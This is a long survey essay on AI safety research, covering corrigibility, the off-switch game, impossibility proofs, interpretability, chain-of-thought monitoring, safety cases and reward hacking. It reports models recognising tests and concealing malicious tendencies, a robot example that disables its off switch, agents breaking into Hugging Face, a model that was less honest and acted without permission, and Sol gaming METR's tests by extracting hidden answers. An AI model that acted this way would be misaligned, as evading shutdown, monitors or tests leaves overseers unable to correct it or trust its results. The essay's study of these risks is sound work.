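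The results hold across architectures, but only for agents that maximise a utility function. Soares and colleagues think it "quite likely" that the eventual theory of corrigibility will look nothing like theirs. The five conditions should remain useful for longer than the mathematics, because they make sense for any system that can act in the world, whether or not it maximises anything. A developer can therefore use them to design tests.

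### The off-switch game

An agent that is merely indifferent to its off switch won't protect it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions in which an agent would want to keep the switch. Their game is played by a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

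The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. The human knows. Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot that defers gets the good outcome when the action is good and avoids the bad one when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot benefits because it learns about what the human wants from her decision. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her decision and would do at least as well to ignore it.

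Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, but the human wrongly switches it off one time in ten. Acting at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot does better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot that is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the human never errs. A small rate of human error therefore reverses the conclusion, and an engineer would want a theorem to rule out such reversals.

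Uncertainty gives the robot some tolerance for human error. With the original odds of 0.6 and 0.4, and a human who gets one decision in ten wrong in either direction, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6

which still beats 0. She could get up to three decisions in seven wrong before the robot did better by switching itself off. But the tolerance shrinks as the robot learns. If *p* is the probability it gives to +10, acting at once is worth 30*p* − 20, and deferring to this human is worth 11*p* − 2. Once *p* passes 18/19, or about 95%, the robot does better to act without asking. A robot that keeps studying what people want will probably get there sooner or later, at least for some actions.

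Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

incentive to defer = variance of the belief × responsiveness of the human − size of the mean × probability of a correction

The human is responsive if she becomes more likely to let an action go ahead as its value to her rises. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is unsure and she is a good judge, but stops deferring when it has a firm opinion and she overrules it for poor reasons. People would sometimes want it not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the toddler an off switch.

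*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, because a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and a simple model of human mistakes are usually unrealistic. The robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Such extensions bring the abstract description closer to real cases, and researchers can make them without waiting for a real robot.

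Designers can't simply keep the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grows with the number of options it has. They also note that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

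Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection a year before the game appeared. An AI that is unsure of people's preferences is still sure of the method its programmers gave it for discovering them, and that method may be wrong. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and trust that it will stop if they complain. It will investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot already aims at what is truly best for the human, but giving a machine that aim is most of the control problem.

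### Logical induction

MIRI's most substantial theorem addresses a gap in probability theory, which covers uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin landed, but not uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. No real reasoner has time to work out everything that follows from its beliefs. A machine faces the same limit when it predicts what a program will do or what a successor will conclude.

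*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

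Suppose a reasoner will always pay 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if a given distant digit of π is a 7. A trader who keeps selling it such shares for different digits will pay out on about one in ten, and so make about 20 cents a share on average, forever. To avoid this, the reasoner has to move its price towards 10 cents, which corresponds to a 10% probability, the sensible belief for someone who can't compute the digit.

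Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm and prove that it meets this standard. They also prove that any logical inductor has many good properties. It learns patterns among mathematical statements well before anyone can prove the statements, and its beliefs become consistent in the limit. It also comes to know its own beliefs, and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. This trust is relevant to the problem of successors, because a machine's future self is one of the smarter reasoners it may have to trust.

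"Logical Induction" acknowledges that its algorithm wastes resources, doesn't decide what to think about, and has its good properties only in the limit or after a time that may be enormously long. It calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Like Shannon's chess player, the algorithm is an ideal that nobody can run. But Shannon's ideal led to working programs because programmers could cut his search short and still get good moves. No comparable shortcut from logical induction to a safer AI has yet appeared.

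### Proofs that something is impossible

If no procedure of some general kind can exist, researchers can stop looking for one, whatever architecture future systems have. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues claim in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no general procedure for containment can exist. They build on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

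No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would hurt people. Suppose such a harm checker existed. Take any program, and write a new one that first runs it in isolation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program hurts people exactly when the original stops, so checking the new program for harm would show whether the original stops. The harm checker could therefore be used to determine, for every program, whether it stops, which Turing proved is impossible.

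The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that works on *every* program, which is less than the title suggests. The makers of a superintelligence need to check only one program, and they can choose which. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify programs of restricted kinds, including some that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence would be too general for this, since its makers would write it in a language that can express any computation and give it the state of the world as input. But not every program in such a language is hard to check, since it is obvious that a program that just prints one word will stop.

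An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used in 2016 now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify one. They noted that nobody knew which program with five internal states was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates had not been successfully analyzed. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. It took decades to solve, but it was solved even though the general problem is unsolvable.

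The theorem also does not rule out a control that blocks everything it cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to run otherwise. Such a cautious control would keep people safe, but it would fail their definition because it would sometimes block harmless actions. In practice, though, it might block nearly everything useful that a superintelligence could do.

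*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several later results that are closer to the systems companies now build. In one, a 2026 proof, Ayushi Agarwal shows that deciding whether a simple neural network has a given alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, like the halting problem. Agarwal also shows that no finite set of observations can generally certify good behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs, which is a mathematical version of Bostrom's doubt about trials.

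Großmann concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. He concedes that these are worst-case results, so they do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. A rival programme he names, Guaranteed Safe AI, relies on the possibility that verification may be feasible in some restricted cases. Its proponents want to combine a model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann objects that the guarantee would only be as good as the model of the world, and that an accurate model of an open and changing world is a lot to assume.

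He also doubts that near-perfect safety would be enough, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion. People can recover from a thousand small failures, but even that rate is far too high if any single failure of control could be permanent.

This shows that nobody can prepare a universal test in advance and apply it to whatever system turns up. The control problem may still have a solution, but to prove that a superintelligence is safe, people will have to build it in a way that makes such a proof possible.

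### Do trained neural networks fit the theory?

A reader who commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed. The reader wrote that safety and capability would have to "co-evolve", and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

Trained neural networks strengthen the objection. Utility indifference requires a programmer to add a correction to the agent's utility function, but the developers of a neural network never write such a function, so they have nowhere to add even a perfect correction. They choose a measure to train on and adjust millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well, and any aims it then has are a by-product. The off-switch game requires a robot with calibrated doubts about what people value, and no setting in a neural network corresponds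 to those doubts. A network may not even have stable aims, in which case theorems about maximisers would barely apply to it.

The theorems about shutdown become worrying when a system's utility function concerns lasting results in the world, and competence alone doesn't guarantee that it does. Defenders of the theory can reply that a system has to become more like a maximiser as it gets better at reaching goals, because a planner with inconsistent preferences wastes effort undoing its own work. This reply has some merit, but it is weaker than it seems because any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, if only one that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour.

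MIRI knew about the problem. In his Google talk, Soares warned that training a black box to score well should by default produce a system whose goal matches the intended one during training but departs from it in new situations. He thought the most important task was to find a design that lets people look inside and compare the two goals. MIRI also changed its research because of this problem. Weeks before it published logical induction, it announced in *New paper* (2016) that it would from then on spend about half its time on a new agenda for learning systems.

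By MIRI's own account, it focused on agent foundations from 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020. It then largely gave up hope that technical solutions would arrive in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), its new chief executive, wrote that the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI made policy and public communication its priority. The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. A MIRI newsletter described this as a parting of ways, after which the researchers would continue independently. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that the institute had "eliminated" the team and that he had not yet found money to continue.

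In December, MIRI (2024) explained its retreat. It said that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research. This was a judgement about time. MIRI did not say that its theorems were false or that it had asked the wrong questions, so its statement does not show that the theory was useless. Still, the institute had started early, on problems it had picked partly because they looked tractable, and a decade later it had no method that a developer could use. That record is discouraging for anyone who hopes to finish most of the work before the architecture is known, although the effort was tiny compared with what companies spend on AI.

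Formal work on systems in general continued elsewhere in 2025 and 2026, much of it on limits, including Agarwal's proof. Großmann cites another example, a 2026 model by Mattsson and colleagues of an AI that can't tell well-meaning users from malicious ones. In their model, any advice that fully helps the well-meaning user also helps the malicious one. The result applies whether the adviser is a neural network, a handwritten program or a person, so developers can rely on it wherever the assumption about users holds.

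There are also two good reasons to continue with the constructive side. First, neural networks may not be the last architecture. If the system that reaches superintelligence has an explicit goal or an explicit model of what people want, work on utility functions could suddenly become relevant again, with little time to start it from nothing. Second, if the theory fits a design poorly, that can be a reason to avoid the design. Soares argued in his talk that some of the work has to come early because certain lines of AI research may lead to systems that are much easier to align than others. A developer who knows what corrigibility requires has a reason to prefer a design that lets people check for it.

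## Which parts have to wait for the architecture, and can the architecture be chosen?

Most practical safety methods work better on some designs than on others, because each relies on a feature that some systems lack. This difference is what allows a developer to prefer a design that people can check. The feature a method relies on may be a structure inside the network, a tendency such as reasoning in English, or the observed behaviour of one finished system. When a system lacks that feature, researchers have to rebuild the method or do without it.

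### Reading a network's internal states

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads the list and adds to its values. After the last layer, the network multiplies the list by a fixed output matrix to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In the middle layers, the list holds intermediate results that mean nothing to a human reader.

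Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to turn many of those intermediate results into words. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change to the list would alter the list at the last layer, both at the same token and at every later one. They average the answer over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives them one matrix for each layer, *J*, that converts the layer's numbers into the last layer's terms. Apart from some rescaling, the reading is

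token scores = output matrix × *J* × residual stream at that layer

A toy network has two numbers in its residual stream and two words in its vocabulary. At the last layer, the first number is the score for "fake" and the second is the score for "real". If a middle layer holds (1, 3), reading it as if it were the last layer gives "real". But if the layers in between usually swap the two numbers, *J* swaps them too, and the reading becomes (3, 1), or "fake". An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out this conversion, so it gives gibberish for the earlier layers.

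The J-lens is directly relevant to the treacherous turn because it can sometimes show that a system has recognised a test. In some alignment tests of Anthropic's models, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the readings, although the model had written nothing of the kind. When they suppressed those internal representations, the model showed some malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. They also found "secretly" and "trick" in the readings from a model that researchers had trained to write harmful code.

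Developers could therefore give less weight to a good result if the readings show that the model recognised the test. The absence of such readings is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. A model might recognise a test without leaving a visible trace.

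Every term in the formula refers to part of a network that has a vocabulary, an output matrix and layers through which researchers can trace the effect of a small change. A system that controlled a factory and never produced words would have no vocabulary for the method to use. The method carries over between transformers well enough that Hugging Face's *J-Space* could reproduce a small example on an open model, but researchers have to recalculate the method's matrices for each new model, which requires a running copy.

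### Reading what a model writes down

A transformer can do only a limited number of processing steps in a row before it has to produce a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says the leading models have around 100 layers, which allows about 100 steps. For harder problems, the model writes an intermediate result as text, reads it back and continues. Companies introduced this chain of thought to make models more capable, but it also allowed people or AI monitors to follow much of the reasoning.

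Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A network that can do 100 steps per pass needs at least ten passes, so it has to write notes at least nine times between them. A network that can do 200 steps per pass needs to write notes only four times. One that can do all 1,000 doesn't need to write any, so a monitor that relies on the notes would have nothing to read.

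In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups distinguished two reasons why a model might reason in legible text. It may need to, because the task is too long to do in one pass, or it may only tend to. The tendency comes from training and can change with further training, while the need comes from the architecture. Korbak and colleagues warned that designs able to reason at length without words would remove that need. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that they called the opportunity to monitor this reasoning "unique" but "fragile".

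Reading models' chains of thought has proved valuable. OpenAI has said that it helped the company catch misbehaviour while training a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators relied on the transcripts to work out what happened. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who led the investigation at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as writing that a lack of transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

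In September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth. Such a network sends its intermediate results back through its own layers, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra resembles the second network in the example more than the third, and still has to write down much of its reasoning.

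OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release, acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, blamed the decline on the model's greater intelligence rather than on "architecture changes". Both intelligence and architecture changed between Sol and Astra, so comparing the two models cannot show which caused the decline. Separating the two causes would require comparing models of equal ability, one with recurrence and one without.

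If recurrence is the cause, developers could restore some of the lost visibility by abandoning recurrence. Korbak's explanation is more worrying because it implies that monitoring gets worse as models improve, even if their design stays the same. He also wrote that monitoring has "no good substitute now". The J-lens might become part of a substitute, since a transformer that loops still has a residual stream and a vocabulary, but researchers would have to check that the lens's readings still mean the same thing.

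The loss of visibility also makes OpenAI's encouraging result about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Astra may well behave better, but if the monitors that raise the flags rely partly on written reasoning, some of the drop may come from misbehaviour they can no longer detect.

### Arguing that a particular system is safe

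Builders of nuclear plants and aircraft have long had to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments for AI in 2024. It aimed for a clear argument that outsiders can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It did not aim for a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety, which it thought "probably infeasible".

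If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95% confident that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand. This holds only if real use resembles the tests and the system behaves the same in both. The result also applies only to the system that was tested. To extend it to another system, someone has to argue that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

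Even closely related models can differ in alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. A safety case based on the results for GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra.

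Old tests can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. Someone who had thought hard about what persistence makes possible would probably have come up with some of those tests beforehand.

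OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Developers therefore need evidence about a model that does not fully exist yet. They can get some of it from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The guidelines recommend using checkpoints to attack the environment that is supposed to contain the model, so that engineers can find and close the gaps before training goes further, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. Developers can also gather evidence from smaller training runs, as OpenAI did in August while it held back its largest planned run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major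 frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it may be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had begun to use them by November, reviewing its own models before they move from training to internal use and again before release.

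### What each part of a solution needs

Researchers may know nothing about a design, or only its broad type, such as "a transformer trained on text". They may know its exact details before anyone has trained it, or they may have a running copy. The table shows what they can settle at each of these stages.

| Component | Nothing about the design | Its broad type | Its exact details | A running copy |
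|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values to aim for | Whose wishes count, and by what procedure people decide | Whether to write the aims as rules, examples or a goal | How the aims enter the training data | Whether the system interprets them as people meant |
| Training method | Conditions that any trained system should meet, such as accepting shutdown | Candidate methods, with trials on smaller systems | The data, rewards and order of training | Whether training produced the intended aims |
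| Internal checks | What to look for, such as signs that a system has recognised a test | Tools such as the J-lens | Where in the system to apply them | The readings, and whether they are reliable |
| Tests | Which failures would be unacceptable | Ways to provoke and measure those failures | Trials that match the system's tools and memory | The results |
| Deployment limits | Who may use the system, and who can stop it | What monitors can observe | Which permissions each tool requires | Whether the limits hold, and how much access is justified |

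Only the work in the first row can mostly be done without knowing the design, and even a perfectly chosen aim may come out differently once a real system has learned it. Every row has some work in the last column, which nobody can do early. But a team that has done the work in the other columns will start on the last one with tools to try and questions to answer, instead of having to invent both with the system already running. Bostrom has since used the term "safety windfall" for the burst of progress he expects once researchers have the real system to study.

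Deployment limits such as isolation can be applied without knowing a system's architecture, but how strong they must be depends on the system. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models. It now cuts training systems off from the internet entirely and has its strongest models look for ways out. Engineers learn whether the isolation is good enough by testing it against a system at least as capable as the one it contains.

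### Two bets on the design

Anyone who works on the second column before superintelligence exists has to guess which broad type will matter. Paul Christiano's November 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment* argued for one guess, "prosaic" AI, meaning a human-level system that developers build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network might reproduce people's quick judgements, and that simple additions such as memory, together with some form of reinforcement learning, might supply the other abilities such a system needs.

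Christiano argued that this was plausible enough to plan for, though he did not claim to know that it would happen. He thought researchers could start at once because they already had systems of roughly the right kind to experiment on, and he doubted that waiting would teach them much of importance. Having the finished system might make them several times more efficient, he thought, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. If he is right, Bostrom's concession about architecture matters less than it seems to, because the elements that have to wait are mostly details.

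Developments since 2016 have largely favoured this bet. Companies have produced today's models by enlarging neural networks, training them on text and then applying reinforcement learning, which is close to what Christiano described. But models that reason at length in writing became common only around 2024, so researchers who correctly guessed the broad type of architecture in 2016 could not have built a monitor for that reasoning. Two years after such models became common, recurrence may be making such monitoring less effective.

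Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, takes the opposite view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers refine them, and that somebody will eventually find a different, far more efficient learning algorithm. His main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of roughly 100 million repeating units with much the same structure. He regards it as a single general learning algorithm. The plan for the whole brain has to fit into a small genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign of their brains.

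Byrnes argues that language models get most of their power from imitating human writing, which takes them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but not far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to build up its knowledge from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to make such a program as good as a skilled human player, and very little more to make it far better. He therefore expects the brain-like design to look useless for a long time. He guesses that once it becomes impressive at all, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's ratio would then be so low that a fast takeoff would not require AI systems to improve themselves.

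One reply, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a powerful algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare in technologies that promise large profits. But he points out that people took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof may turn out to be short and elegant once someone finds it, and so could a theory of intelligence.

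The cortex shows that an algorithm other than a transformer can produce general intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about how easily engineers could copy that algorithm. Byrnes notes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without explaining how the cortex works, which is some evidence that the last stage will be slow too. His figure of 0 to 30 person-years is, by his own account, a guess. He also expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to programming libraries, and never to become autonomous researchers. Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads is some evidence against that forecast, although people still supervise the work.

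If Byrnes is right, safety work on language models would transfer badly to a brain-like system. Such a system might have no token vocabulary for the J-lens to use, and it need not write down its thoughts. Tests would also go out of date quickly because the system would keep learning after its release. Byrnes points out that it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. But he thinks researchers can prepare because brains are available to study now, and that they should do so while the new design still looks irrelevant. His bet therefore does not leave the architecture completely unknown.

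The two bets call for different preparations, and Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance have chosen the first. Whether that is too many depends on the odds that each bet is right and on how quickly the benefit of adding people declines. If work on one type of design doesn't help with the other, and progress on each grows with the square root of the number of people, then four times as many people make twice the progress. Under those assumptions, putting 95% of people on language models is best if the chance that present designs reach superintelligence first is about 81%. If instead each doubling of staff adds the same amount of progress, that division is best when the chance is 95%.

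Someone who gives Byrnes a one-in-ten chance of being right could therefore defend the present division on the first assumption or criticise it on the second. Work that suits both types of design, such as deciding what to aim for, avoids this problem. So does some of the theory of agents, which may even fit a brain-like system better than it fits a language model.

### Designs that people could choose for safety

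Under both bets, safety researchers have to predict the architecture, but they could also try to influence it. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) gives a modest example of an AI that chooses advertisements to maximize profit. One part of the AI lists the advertisements it could show. A second part removes the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements aimed at children, using rules that lawyers and programmers have written by hand. A third part estimates how profitable each remaining advertisement would be, and the AI shows the one with the highest estimate.

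The second part is an expert system, a technology most fashionable in the 1980s. Holtman argues that machine-learning researchers overlook such techniques because they are out of fashion, although people can inspect them and work out the worst they could do. The filter works with any kind of learning system that estimates the profits. But the approach is still far from controlling a superintelligence, because somebody has to describe every action in terms the rules can recognise, which is easy for a list of advertisements but very hard for a long plan in the outside world.

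Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme that combines a world model, a statement of what is safe and a verifier, extends the same idea to much more powerful systems. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In one version, the powerful AI never acts directly. If people ask it for a program to manage the batteries on a power grid, it also has to supply a proof that, according to the world model, the voltage will almost certainly stay within limits. A separate, much simpler program then checks the proof.

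Checking a proof step by step is far easier than finding one, so engineers can trust the checker without trusting the AI or knowing how it works. The safety of the whole system then depends very little on the AI's architecture, but this approach requires people to know far more about the world. Großmann's doubt about accurate world models applies here. Specifying what is safe is also a problem. Engineers know what voltage a grid can tolerate, but nobody has a comparable specification for advice to a government.

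In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose changing the most intelligent component itself. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions using all the plausible theories, weighted by probability. The developers would not train it to imitate or please people. If it had no goals in the world, the argument from instrumental convergence would not apply to it.

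A Scientist AI could help people do research, or act as a guardrail for systems that take actions. Suppose an AI agent wants to change a hospital's software for ordering drugs. The most likely theory, with 90% probability, predicts no harm, while another, with 10% probability, predicts dangerous mix-ups. A system that relied only on its best theory would approve the change. The Scientist AI would report a 10% risk, and if the hospital tolerated only 1%, the guardrail would block the change until someone had looked into it.

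The proposal depends on training producing a system without goals, which developers would have to verify like any other claim about a system's motivation. It also depends on how people use the system. Someone could repeatedly ask a good predictor which action would best achieve some aim, then have a simple program carry out the answers. The combination would be an agent, even though the predictor alone was not.

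Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in funding. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that the research had made him much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. The Scientist AI was then still a research programme, with no system on the scale of the leading commercial models.

### Why the safer design may lose

The main objection to choosing a design for its safety is that somebody may build a less safe one first because it is cheaper or more capable. Recurrent depth, Hashim explains, gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model but makes the model's workings less visible. Adding safeguards to an existing design can also take computing power. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, Help Net Security reports, so a fixed supply of chips running those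 models does about five-sixths as much work (1 ÷ 1.2).

An unfamiliar design would start further behind, because companies have spent years and vast sums improving transformers. Most customers will also pay more for an agent that does a job than for an adviser that predicts how the job would turn out.

Bengio's proposal to use Scientist AI as a guardrail partly answers this. A company could keep its agent and add Scientist AI to check it, and would pay for the check much as it now pays for monitoring. But Scientist AI has to predict the consequences of what the agent proposes, and it may miss a danger in the plan if the agent is far more capable. Somebody would therefore have to keep Scientist AI close to the level of the best commercial systems, which LawZero cannot do on its original budget.

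Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI hope that some customers will pay for the guarantee itself. Dalrymple has led a £59 million programme on the idea at ARIA, a British government research agency, with power grids among the intended uses. A grid operator cannot tolerate rare failures and might well accept a less capable system that comes with a proof. Success there would improve the tools and train people to use them, but it would not stop a company in another market from selling a more powerful system without a proof.

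The remaining option is for governments or the industry to require safer designs of everyone. Holtman addresses his paper to regulators and the public so that they know what they can demand. OpenAI's leaders proposed a requirement of this kind late in 2026, as described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would follow shared standards and show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. At the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. A company that kept its models legible would then no longer lose ground to one that did not. OpenAI complained that it had paused training, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards.

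The proposal does not settle who would enforce the standards, and its main measure is specific to one type of design. OpenAI would set the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A brain-like system not designed to predict text might have no meaningful perplexity, and could pass every level without triggering a review.

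Standards also work best while only a few companies can build the most capable systems. Byrnes doesn't expect that to last. He thinks a human-level system of the new kind could train on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it to build a superintelligence. Regulators could not inspect them all. The one way he sees to slow this down is for a single group to get well ahead, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for careful testing, which he expects would add months at best. A safer version of the design would have to be ready by then, because nobody would have time to develop one.

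## How well did early work fit the systems that were later built?

Researchers who worked on AI safety before about 2020 could not study the models that companies now sell. Comparing their predictions and methods with those models tests Bostrom's claim that solving more of the problem in advance improves the odds. Early researchers could help by predicting a failure, so that developers knew what to look for, or by supplying a remedy that developers later used.

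### Reward hacking

A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure its makers chose without doing what they wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean up. And if its designers notice that thorough cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

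Reward hacking was known before Amodei and colleagues wrote about it. They cite an older experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to evolve a circuit that kept time, and instead evolved a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. They added six general causes and predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex. One cause is complexity itself, since an agent with more strategies to choose from is more likely to find one that exploits a flaw. Another is that a physical machine has to compute every score, however abstract, and an agent that can act widely enough may be able to reach that machine.

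*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several such problems into small computer games. In one, the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket on its head. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what they wanted. Two standard learning algorithms did well on the visible score but failed on the hidden one. The researchers expected this because nothing in the algorithms dealt with the difference between the two scores.

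METR (2026) faced the same gap between two scores when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In its trial submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark it. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

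The result depends on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours, and it solves four, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. So its time horizon is below 20 hours by the first method and above it by the other two.

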